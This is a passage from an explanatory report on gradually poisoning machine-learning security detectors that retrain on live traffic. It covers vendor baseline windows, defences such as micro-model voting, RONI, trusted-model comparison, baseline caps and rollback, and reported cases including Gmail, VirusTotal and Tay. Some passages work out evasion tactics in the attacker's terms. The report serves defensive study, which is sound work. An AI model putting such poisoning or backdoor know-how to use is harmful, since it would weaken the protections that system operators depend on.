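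CloudWatch customers can exclude chosen periods, such as the days of a software release, from the model's training data. An operator who knew when an attack began could exclude the attack period too. This may not help much against gradual poisoning, because an attack that has lasted more than two weeks has contaminated all the data the model trains on.

GuardDuty is a security product that looks for intruders in AWS accounts. It has continuously modelled the commands that users and programs send to AWS services within an account since 2021, according to AWS's *Amazon GuardDuty introduces new machine learning capability* (2021). AWS says GuardDuty has a learning period of up to two weeks for a new database, during which it may not raise alerts about unusual logins. If an intruder is already logging in during that period, GuardDuty may well learn those logins as normal.

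Microsoft Sentinel, which collects and analyses security records from across an organisation, combines individual and pooled baselines. To determine whether an action is uncommon, it compares the action with 10 days of the user's own history and with 180 days of history for the user's peers and the whole organisation. It also checks separately whether the user has done it at all in the past 180 days.

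Suppose an intruder with a stolen account starts creating administrator accounts. The check for first-time actions should flag the first one. If nobody investigates and the intruder continues daily, then after 10 days every day in the user's short history will include this action, and it may stop counting as uncommon for that user. The comparisons with peers and with the organisation still draw on about 170 days from before the intrusion and on everyone else's activity, so they should keep flagging the action unless other people also do it often. This is inferred from the published windows and has not been tested. Microsoft's reference does not specify how rare an action must be to count as uncommon, or whether activity that has raised an alert is excluded from later baselines.

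Some of Sentinel's windows are shorter still. Microsoft has said its baselines run from 10 days to six months, but its reference tables list seven days for bursts of similar operations and five days for unusual numbers of devices added or deleted. An intruder who added slightly more devices each day could replace the five-day history in less than a week. A short window suits legitimate users, whose workloads may change from one week to the next.

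Most of Sentinel's machine-learning rules compare the past day with the training period before it, which suggests daily retraining, although Microsoft does not give an interval. The population differs from rule to rule. The rule for unusual activity in Exchange, Microsoft's email system, trains on seven days of behaviour from all users who are not administrators. The rule for excessive downloads measures each account's download volume and trains on 14 days of data. By the reasoning above, one stolen account would have little influence on the email model, but it could have a great deal on the download model if that model keeps a separate history for each account.

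Readers can tell from published settings like these where poisoned data could enter a product, but not whether an attack would succeed, because the vendor may run further, undisclosed checks.

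## What checks can catch a poisoned update?

Before a new model goes live, the operator collects data, selects what to train on and trains a candidate. Each stage allows a different check, and the operator can still withdraw the model after it goes live. Self-filtering checks the collected data using only the current model, which the attacker's last batch of poisoned data may already have shifted.

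### A vote among time slices

Cretu, Stavrou and colleagues (2008), in *Casting out Demons*, let many models judge the data. They cut the training traffic into slices of a few hours and train a small "micro-model" on each. Every micro-model then labels every packet 0 for normal or 1 for abnormal. The packet's score is the weighted average

score = (w₁L₁ + … + w_N L_N) / (w₁ + … + w_N),

where Lᵢ is the label from micro-model i and wᵢ is its weight, either the same for all or the number of packets it trained on. Packets that score above a threshold V are dropped, and the real detector trains on the rest.

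The method assumes that any particular attack is short-lived. A worm, for example, fades from the traffic once administrators patch their machines. It contaminates the micro-models trained on traffic from the outbreak, but the others outvote them as long as the contaminated share stays below 1 − V.

Cretu and colleagues tested this on 500 hours of traffic to three servers, including real attacks on web forum software. They built 100 micro-models from the first 300 hours, had them vote on the next 100 hours, and used the last 100 hours as the test. The two detectors they used, Anagram and Payl, model the short byte sequences in normal packets.

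| Detector and server | Attacks caught, no vote | Attacks caught, with vote | False positives, no vote | False positives, with vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anagram, www1 | 0% | 100% | 0.07% | 0.10% |
| Anagram, www | 0% | 100% | 0.01% | 0.34% |
| Anagram, lists | 0% | 100% | 0.04% | 0.10% |
| Payl, www1 | 0% | 76.8% | 0.84% | 6.64% |
| Payl, www | 40% | 61% | 6.02% | 10.43% |
| Payl, lists | 64.2% | 86.5% | 64.14% | 2.40% |

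Without the vote, Anagram caught nothing because its training data contained the same attacks and it had learned them as normal. The vote also discards harmless but rare traffic, such as the random parts of web cookies. With the vote, Anagram's false alarms on the www server rose from about 66 to about 2,200, out of about 656,000 packets received during the test.

Cretu and colleagues propose sending flagged packets to a shadow server, a heavily monitored copy of the real one that shows whether a packet does any damage. One such monitor makes a server 44 times slower, but diverting only 0.1% of packets increases the average delay by about 4%. But the shadow server can't detect chaff, because chaff doesn't have to do any damage.

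They also tested an attack on the vote's main assumption by putting a particular attack packet into every slice and into the data that the micro-models voted on. Anagram's detection rate fell from 100% to between 29% and 38%, depending on the server. The threshold was 0.35, so with equal weights the attacker would have needed to poison only 65 of the 100 slices. That would take very little traffic but at least 195 hours.

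*Temporal Robustness against Data Poisoning* (2023) proposes measuring attacks by how early the poison starts and how long it lasts, since an attacker may be able to add samples easily but can't backdate them. By this measure, the vote resists an attack confined to 64 of the three-hour slices if the clean micro-models recognise it as abnormal. A patient attacker can get around this limit by continuing for longer.

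Cretu and colleagues propose that each site build a second model, from the traffic its vote rejected, and send it to the other sites. When one of three servers was poisoned and the other two had caught the attack, sharing these models restored detection to 100%. The quick method deletes from a site's own model any byte sequences that also appear in the model it receives. This about doubled the false positive rate, or raised it further. A slower method, which checks the original packets again, took between 11 and 33 minutes and did not increase false positives.

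Sharing worked here because the poison was the attack itself, which other sites could recognise. Chaff designed for one site might not appear on any other site's list. Cretu and colleagues also note that a dishonest partner could abuse the scheme, but leave that problem for later work.

### A vote that follows drift

Cretu-Ciocarlie, Stavrou and colleagues (2009), in *Adaptive Anomaly Detection via Self-Calibration and Dynamic Updating*, repeat the vote each time they add a new micro-model. They keep 25 micro-models covering about 75 hours, and each new one replaces the oldest. After each vote, the system builds a new detector. On www1, the whole update took a little over six minutes.

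Over the original 500 hours, updating made little difference because the traffic hardly changed. On www1, it raised the detection rate from 94.7% to 98.4% with almost no change in false positives. On lists, it doubled the false positive rate to 0.26%, and detection stayed at 100%. Updating showed its benefit when the data included traffic collected months apart. The detector that never updated raised alerts on about 7% of the newer traffic, while the updating detector's alert rate fell back below 1% after it adapted.

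This adaptability makes the vote easier to poison. With a threshold of 0.35, an attacker needs to poison 17 of the 25 slices, which takes 51 hours instead of 195. Cretu-Ciocarlie and colleagues acknowledge that their system cannot distinguish a legitimate change from a long attack that slowly pollutes most of the micro-models. They add that the attacker would have to know or guess how fast the system adapts, or find out by trial and error.

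The vote does limit the speed of gradual poisoning. Suppose the operator of the invented host computes a limit for each of the past five weeks, including the latest, at 1.5 times that week's average. A day's uploads enter the training data only if at least three of the five limits accept them, and the live alarm limit still comes from the latest admitted week. An intruder who raises uploads by 20% a week passes, because two weeks' growth is 44% and the three most recent limits all allow it. But the fastest growth that passes falls from just under 50% a week to about 22%, so an intruder growing at the fastest rate reaches 25 GB in the fifth week instead of the third. The vote also makes false alarms last three weeks instead of one if honest uploads suddenly double.

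### Rejecting data that do harm

Another way to select training data is to measure how each item affects the model. "Reject on negative impact" (RONI) trains a model with and without the item, compares the results on trusted examples, and discards the item if including it makes the results worse. *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, 2008) introduced RONI to protect SpamBayes, an open-source spam filter.

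Unlike an anomaly detector, SpamBayes learns from messages labelled as spam or legitimate. The attack on it was also an availability attack, meant to make the filter block so much legitimate mail that the user would give up on it. The attacker sends emails containing an entire dictionary. When the victim correctly labels them as spam, the filter learns to associate ordinary words with spam. When such emails made up 1% of a training set of about 10,000 messages, the filter misclassified 36% of legitimate mail. Rubinstein gives a false positive rate of 40% for this attack in his thesis.

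The 1% is a share of messages, and the attack emails are very long. At 2%, they contained more than six times as many words as all the original mail combined, so at 1% they would still have contained about three times as many.

To test an email with RONI, Nelson and colleagues drew 20 training messages and 50 test messages, trained the filter with and without the email, and repeated this five times with new draws. When trained with any of the dictionary emails, the filter recognised at least 6.8 fewer legitimate messages on average. None of 120 ordinary spam messages reduced the number by more than 4.4, so a cutoff between these values caught every attack email without rejecting any of the ordinary spam.

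RONI failed against a more focused attack, in which the attacker tries to make the filter block one future message, such as a competitor's bid for a contract. He sends spam containing words he expects that message to contain. With 300 of these emails added to an inbox of 5,000, guessing 30% of the words changed the classification of 60% of the target messages. The target message hasn't arrived yet, so a test on existing mail may not show the damage.

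*When Does Machine Learning FAIL?* (2018) tested RONI against an attacker who takes it into account. The poison samples targeted Drebin, an Android malware detector, and were crafted so that each had only a small negative impact. RONI missed most of them, and so did a version that considered the attacker's target. *Manipulating Machine Learning* (2018) tested RONI on regression models, which predict numbers, and found that the model sometimes performed worse with RONI than with no defence.

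RONI struggles to catch gradual poisoning of an anomaly detector because each poison point has so little effect. In a centroid detector trained on 20 points, the training size used in the SpamBayes test, one poison point at the edge of the ball moves the centre by 1/21 of the radius, or 0.048 radii. The closest of Kloft and Laskov's web attacks lay 0.058 radii outside the ball, so the detector would still catch it and RONI would detect no harm. With 1,000 training points, the centre moves only 0.001 radii.

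The operator could test a whole week's data at once, which would show its combined effect. However, a week of new but legitimate behaviour can also make the model worse on trusted examples of the old behaviour. Rejecting that week's data would leave the detector out of date, and to replace the trusted examples, someone would have to decide again what to trust.

A simpler kind of selection discards the items that look most suspicious. *Weaponizing Ground Truth* (2026) tested defences on malware detectors that retrain with labels from antivirus software, and one of these defences removed the most suspicious 5% of each class. Without a defence, the poisoning succeeded against 92% of its targets on average with one source of labels. Most combinations of detector and defence left the success rate nearly unchanged.

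### Replaying known attacks

The operator can test a candidate model on known attacks before deploying it. Cretu and colleagues did something similar when they injected Code Red and other known worms into their traffic. The detectors trained on the sanitised data recognised all the worms.

The simulated floods from the Abilene experiments show how a new model could be required to pass such a test before deployment. An operator who ran them on each new model would have seen the share of missed floods jump after the one-week attack. The pass mark has to stay fixed, because a rule that compared each model only with the previous one might well have accepted every step of the slower attack, in which chaff grew by 2% a week. Over ten weeks, the PCA detector went from missing few floods to missing over half, or roughly five percentage points a week.

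The number of missed attacks also changes late, because a baseline can move a long way before any known attack gets through. Measuring the distance from each known attack to the alarm threshold gives an earlier warning. If the web attack that began 0.058 radii outside the ball is now 0.03 radii outside, the detector still catches it, but with only about half the original margin.

Legitimate drift causes few problems for this check unless normal traffic starts to resemble one of the attacks. If the example host takes on a backup job that sends 25 GB a day, no volume limit can allow the job and still catch a theft of the same size. The operator then has to drop that test or find another measure that distinguishes the backup from the theft.

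An attacker who knows which attacks the operator replays to test an update can poison the detector to miss a different one. Moving a centroid detector's ball towards a new intrusion moves it away from attacks on the opposite side, so the test results for those attacks would improve. This follows from the geometry, but researchers do not seem to have tested whether it defeats a deployment check.

### Comparing with a trusted model

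The operator can compare the candidate with a model trained on trusted data to look for changes that the replayed attacks don't cover. *Analyzing and Mitigating Poisoning Attacks on Flow-Based Intrusion Detection* (Spelter, Loevenich and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the suspect model is a neural network that classifies records of network connections as benign or as one of several kinds of attack. The poison plants a backdoor that makes the network label an attack benign when a particular feature of the traffic takes a value the attacker has chosen. Otherwise, the network works normally.

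Spelter and colleagues train a second network of the same design by distillation, in which one model learns to imitate another's behaviour. They use a small set of data that they assume is clean. They then change one traffic feature at a time on each network to find the smallest change that makes most attacks appear benign, and record how often that change succeeds. The features on which the two networks differ most are the likely triggers.

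Comparing the suspect network with a trusted one matters because clean networks are also sensitive to some features. When the poison used the rate of packets sent back by the server, that feature ranked only 21st in a test of the suspect network alone, but first by a wide margin in the comparison. However, when the trigger was the total time between returning packets, an unpoisoned feature scored slightly higher (0.914 against 0.889), although Spelter and colleagues' summary describes a clear separation in every case.

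They also report that poisoning 0.001% of the training data was enough for an effective backdoor. In their results for password-guessing attacks, however, that amount gave a success rate of only 28%, and reaching 100% took 0.005%.

These experiments tested backdoors in a supervised classifier on one dataset. They did not include gradual poisoning, successive retraining or an attacker who tried to keep the two networks alike. The same comparison could still help with an anomaly detector. The operator would collect recent events that the old model flags and the candidate accepts, and ask someone to explain them. After legitimate changes in traffic, that list would be long and mostly harmless. If the operator shortened it by replacing the trusted model with each week's new one, the comparison would no longer reveal gradual poisoning.

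### Limiting how far the baseline moves

An operator can limit how far the baseline moves without knowing which attack to look for. This check measures the movement directly, whereas the false-positive cap on the centroid detector reacts to a side effect of it. The operator needs one limit for each update and another for the total movement since a person last approved the baseline.

Suppose the invented host's alarm limit can rise by at most 10% at each weekly retraining. The intruder must then wait until the seventh week, instead of the third, to send 25 GB a day without raising an alarm. The cap also prolongs false alarms. If legitimate uploads double to 20 GB, the alarms last four weeks instead of one. The cap delays the poisoning, but enough updates can still move the baseline any distance.

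The total limit stops this gradual attack. If the alarm limit can't pass 20 GB without approval, the intruder can't reach 25 GB unless someone agrees, however slowly he raises it. He can still send almost 20 GB a day indefinitely, nearly 10 GB of it stolen. A business growing by 2% a week would need approval after about 15 weeks. If the reviewer approves such requests automatically, the intruder gets a new allowance each time.

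In a detector with many dimensions, such as a PCA detector, the average change may be small even though one route has become much less protected. A better measure would be the largest undetected flood on each flow, which rises both when chaff turns the components and when it raises the cutoff. The operator could calculate this for all 144 Abilene flows before each deployment and hold back the model if the value for any flow had risen too far. An attacker who knew the limits would presumably stay just below them, so they should be low enough that the operator can tolerate floods of that size. These figures are arithmetic, and no experiment has confirmed them.

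### Rolling back

If someone discovers poisoning after deployment, the operator can restore an earlier version, but it can be hard to tell which versions are clean. Suppose the operator tests for the invented intruder, who raises uploads by 20% a week, by replaying a day of 25 GB against every saved version. Week four's version is the first to accept it, but by week three the limit had already risen from the original 15 GB to 21.6 GB. The operator would have to go back to week one's version to restore a clean limit.

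The operator therefore has to keep old versions for longer than it takes to carry out and discover a slow attack. If an attack is discovered in its tenth week and the operator has kept only the last four weekly versions, all four contain the intruder's data. With weekly retraining, the hardest case that Kravchik and colleagues tested on the water plant would have taken nine months.

Keeping old models takes little storage. On www1, Cretu-Ciocarlie and colleagues' micro-models averaged 483 KB, each trained on about 11 MB of web requests. With one model for every three hours of traffic, a year's models would take up about 1.4 GB and the requests about 32 GB. A backbone or a large company would need far more, and stored traffic may contain private information.

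The raw data are necessary because an old model doesn't reflect legitimate changes in traffic since it was trained. The detector that never updated had an alert rate of about 7%, which gives some idea of how often a restored months-old baseline could raise alerts. If the operator can identify the attacker's traffic, he can remove it from the raw data and train a new model on the rest. Spelter and colleagues also point out that cleaning a poisoned training set requires the original data. Their alternative is to remove the neurons that respond to the trigger and retrain briefly on clean data. This reduced the backdoor's success rate to 3% or less at four of five poisoning levels, but left it at 26% at the other.

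An attacker who knows how long the operator keeps old versions can wait until the last clean one expires before he uses the poisoned baseline. He could also deliberately send easily detected poison, so that repeated rollbacks keep the detector out of date and produce false alarms. Neither tactic seems to have a published test.

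## Has gradual poisoning been seen in real attacks?

Attackers have tried to poison working systems, but the best-documented cases involve a spam filter, a malware-sharing service and a chatbot. None shows an attacker gradually shifting a baseline of network traffic or user behaviour.

### Attempts on Gmail's spam filter

The clearest first-hand account comes from Bursztein, who led Google's anti-abuse research. In *Attacks against machine learning* (2018), he describes how some of the most advanced spammer groups tried to mislead Gmail's filter by reporting huge numbers of spam emails as "not spam". He counts at least four large attempts between the end of November 2017 and early 2018, and says Google sees such attempts regularly.

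The reports could poison the filter only if it learned from them. It probably did to some extent, because Bursztein warns against giving too much weight to the mistakes that users report. He doesn't say whether any of the attempts changed the filter's decisions. He also doesn't describe them as gradual. They were mass submissions, large enough for Google to notice. The spammers could also label a harmful message as harmless for the model, which an attacker on a network usually can't do.

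NIST (2025), the US standards institute, gives a later account that differs from Bursztein's in AI 100-2, its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. It describes several large efforts against the Gmail filter in about 2016, and says the attackers sent millions of emails, which enabled them to send other malicious emails undetected. The attempts Bursztein describes came more than a year later and used false reports, and he doesn't state their result. NIST may be describing different attempts. If both accounts describe the same events, Bursztein's is the better evidence because it comes from the company that ran the filter.

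### Mutant ransomware on VirusTotal

The VirusTotal service collects suspicious files and shows how antivirus products classify them. Developers of malware detectors use those classifications as training labels, so anyone who can upload files may be able to influence the detectors.

MITRE's *ATLAS* (2020), a catalogue of attacks on AI systems, records a case from McAfee's threat researchers, who noticed an unusual rise in reports of one ransomware family. They found that someone had uploaded many samples within a short time. The samples contained equivalent text strings, had the same compile time and shared 74% to 98% of their code. Someone had used metame, a tool that rewrites a program's code, to turn one file into many variants. Some variants could not run but still received the family's label.

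*added VirusTotal case-study*, the text that first added the case to the catalogue, goes further. It credits Christiaan Beek of McAfee and says that most of the files would not run and that the files poisoned the data models used to recognise the family. The evidence for poisoning is thin, because neither account identifies a model that trained on the files or measures a change in what such a model detected. The motive is also uncertain. NIST says the uploads were meant to cause misclassification, but MITRE lists the actor as unknown, and someone merely testing metame against antivirus products might have left the same traces.

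Lan, Demetrio and colleagues have since shown in an experiment that this route can work. They embedded small malicious patterns in harmless programs, which led antivirus engines to label the programs malicious and so contaminated the data for malware classifiers. The result makes the McAfee interpretation more plausible, but it doesn't establish what happened in 2020. Even if the uploads were an attempt at poisoning, they came in a burst rather than gradually.

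### What the known cases have in common

NIST's third example is Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in 2016. Tay updated itself in real time from its conversations with users, who poisoned it in less than 24 hours. Microsoft then took it down.

NIST observes that in all three cases the attackers acted after the model's release and relied on its continuous updating. Anomaly detectors that retrain on live traffic have the same weakness, but NIST's list, published in March 2025, includes no such detector.

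MITRE rates training data poisoning as "Realized", which ranks above "Demonstrated" and "Feasible". The category is broad, covering altered labels, corrupted feedback and poisoned data for generative AI, so the rating shows that attackers poison some training data but not whether they poison network baselines.

### Why the lack of reports is weak evidence

The three known cases were all conspicuous. Gradual poisoning that succeeds raises no alarm, so nobody has a reason to investigate. An operator who later discovers the intrusion by other means needs old baselines or old traffic to find out whether the detector had shifted.

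If each successful campaign had a 1% chance of appearing in a public report, there would be about a 60% chance that fifty campaigns left no public trace. It would take about 300 campaigns for the chance of finding no reports to fall below 5%. If each campaign had a 50% chance of being reported, five would be enough. Nobody knows the real rate, but there are good reasons to think it is low.

Failed campaigns should be easier to see than successful ones, because a step that is too large sets off the alarm. But the analyst who responds sees a jump in traffic, and may well record an ordinary intrusion without looking for the smaller steps that came before it. Some attempts could therefore have been mislabeled, though it is also possible that nobody has tried gradual poisoning in a real attack.

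Even a detailed investigation may not settle whether poisoning was deliberate. MITRE's catalogue includes an espionage case from July 2025 in which Microsoft's incident response team found an intruder who had kept access to a system for several months. If a detector had retrained on that system's traffic throughout, it would have learned the intruder's behaviour as normal whether he intended this or not. (The catalogue doesn't say whether the victim had such a detector.)

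### Reasons to expect the attack

That case supports one argument for expecting gradual poisoning, that some intruders stay long enough to carry it out. Five weekly retrainings fit easily into a stay of several months.

Retraining a detector without human review gives attackers an opportunity to poison it gradually. NIST makes this point about industrial plants, where operators often retrain detectors on operating data to allow for drift. It bases the point on research and cites no plant where an attacker has done this.

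The traffic is also cheap to send. By Kloft and Laskov's formula, one or two requests a second would be enough to poison a detector on a site with a million honest requests a day. Sending requests from many apparent users costs more, but Bursztein describes busy black markets in accounts and internet addresses, which grew because so many companies limit what each user can do.

Bursztein advises defenders to assume that attackers actively try to shift the boundary between abusive and legitimate use. His evidence is strong for spam. Spammers profit from a weaker filter every day, and losing an account does them little harm, so they can keep trying. An intruder with one valuable foothold in a company has more to lose.

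### Reasons to doubt it

Anyone who can send traffic to a detector that learns from live traffic controls part of its training data. NIST considers poisoning "difficult to mount in the real world" because the attacker needs control over the training process. That is a good argument about models that developers train once on carefully chosen data, but it applies much less to these detectors.

A better objection is that the attacker rarely knows how well the poisoning is working. A spammer can open his own Gmail account and see whether his messages reach the inbox, but an intruder in a company network may not know when the detector retrains, where its threshold lies or whether his last batch of chaff entered the training window. He knows only that nobody has removed him yet, and he could lose his access if he tests the threshold by exceeding it. Defenders can add to this uncertainty, and Bursztein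 recommends giving attackers as little feedback as possible and delaying the rest.

Attackers also have simpler ways to avoid detection. NIST cites a study by Apruzzese and colleagues of a commercial detector for phishing pages, which imitate real websites to steal passwords. The researchers found 100 pages that attackers had altered to fool the detector among 4,600 that it was unsure about. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images, without using the optimisation methods that researchers favour. The sample may understate the attackers' skill, because it would not include pages that fooled the detector completely.

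The intruder in the 2025 espionage case hid his communications by sending them through an OpenAI API for software developers. On a network where programs regularly use that service, such traffic may look normal from the start, so an intruder would not need to poison the detector.

Some attackers make no apparent effort to look normal. When the price of Bitcoin rose sharply in 2017, criminals took over Google Cloud computers to mine cryptocurrency. Bursztein reports that Google used an anomaly detector to find these computers, whose activity changed drastically once mining began. The attackers he describes did not first increase the activity gradually to shift the detector's baseline. Any miners who did would have been harder to find, and so less likely to appear in his account.

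Poisoning may also gain a patient thief very little. On the invented host, the intruder who raised uploads by 20% a week could steal about 275 GB in five weeks. By simply taking just under 5 GB a day, he would stay below the original 15 GB limit and get the same amount in eight weeks. (His steady theft would still raise a retrained limit, even if he had never heard of poisoning.)

Some attacks, however, can't be split into small pieces. A flood has to be large to overwhelm its victim, and a false sensor reading has to be large enough to shut down a plant. Deliberate gradual poisoning therefore makes most sense for an attacker who needs one big event and can spend weeks preparing for it. Such attackers are probably much rarer than spammers or data thieves, but they could do more harm.

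### What NIST recommends

NIST's taxonomy defines common terms and surveys possible defences. It defines poisoning broadly, as an attack during a model's training stage, and describes retraining to keep up with drift as an opportunity for attackers.

NIST's classification of these attacks can mislead an operator. It puts the attacks on industrial detectors and centroid detectors under availability poisoning, which it describes as a general degradation of the model. In the older vocabulary of Barreno and colleagues, by contrast, an attack that makes a detector miss intrusions violates integrity. NIST says availability poisoning is "usually detectable by monitoring the standard performance metrics" of a model. Such monitoring works when someone has correct labels and the damage is large. An operator of the Abilene network, without a list of missed floods, would have seen only a drop in false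 alarms.

NIST prefers to stop poisoning before or during training. It recommends cleaning the training data, for example with the vote among micro-models that Cretu and colleagues devised, and using training methods that limit the influence of bad samples. Data cleaning assumes that poisoned samples typically differ from regular ones, a difference that a gradual poisoner tries to avoid. NIST also describes poison forensics, which traces an attack back to the training samples that caused it. This could help after an attack is discovered, if the operator still has the samples.

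According to NIST, most defences against attacks on machine learning have not been proven secure, and developers adopt them because they seem to work in practice.

### The joint guidance of May 2025

On 22 May 2025, the US National Security Agency published *AI Data Security* with two other American agencies and the cybersecurity agencies of Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The guidance names three main areas of risk: the data supply chain, "maliciously modified" or poisoned data, and data drift. It lists poisoning as a risk from data collection onwards and drift as a risk once a system is in use, so an operator who retrains a live detector has to deal with both at once.

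In their most relevant advice, the agencies call for verification and validation "each time new data or user feedback is introduced into the model", and want operators to protect such data as carefully as the original training data. Taken literally, this means checking a detector every night if it retrains nightly, and after every event if it learns continuously. No staff could do that by hand, so the checks would have to be automatic, with people reviewing only the doubtful cases.

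The agencies also ask operators to record where data came from and to keep a signed, append-only log of changes. They recommend cryptographic hashes and digital signatures to reveal tampering. These measures work well against someone who alters stored records, but a gradual poisoner sends real traffic, which the log records correctly under a valid signature. Recording where data came from is more useful here, because it can show that one client supplied most of the data behind a suspicious change. The log can also preserve the clean data needed for a rollback, although the agencies accept that operators may have to delete old material.

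Other recommendations suit purchased datasets better than live traffic. The agencies advise using only authoritative sources where possible, but a detector on a public server has to learn from whoever connects. They also say that suspicious data found when checking an incoming dataset "should not be stored". A security team would be safer storing it separately from the training set, because it may be the only evidence of an attack.

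The law firm Alston & Bird (2025) advises organisations to respond to the guidance by updating their incident response plans, auditing existing AI projects and having several departments review them. For a retrained detector, a useful audit would check who can add to the training data and how long old baselines are kept.

Bursztein's 2018 advice is more specific about poisoning than the agencies' general rules. He recommends that no small group of users or addresses supply a large part of the training data, which limits the attacker's share in Kloft and Laskov's formula. The easiest of their web attacks needed 5.5% of the traffic. If no address could supply more than 0.1% of the training data, the attacker would need at least 55 addresses, which the black markets make affordable.

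He also recommends comparing each new model with the previous one on the same traffic, and releasing it only if it correctly classifies a "golden dataset" of known attacks and normal content. The golden dataset is the better safeguard against slow poisoning, for the same reason that replayed attacks need a fixed pass mark.
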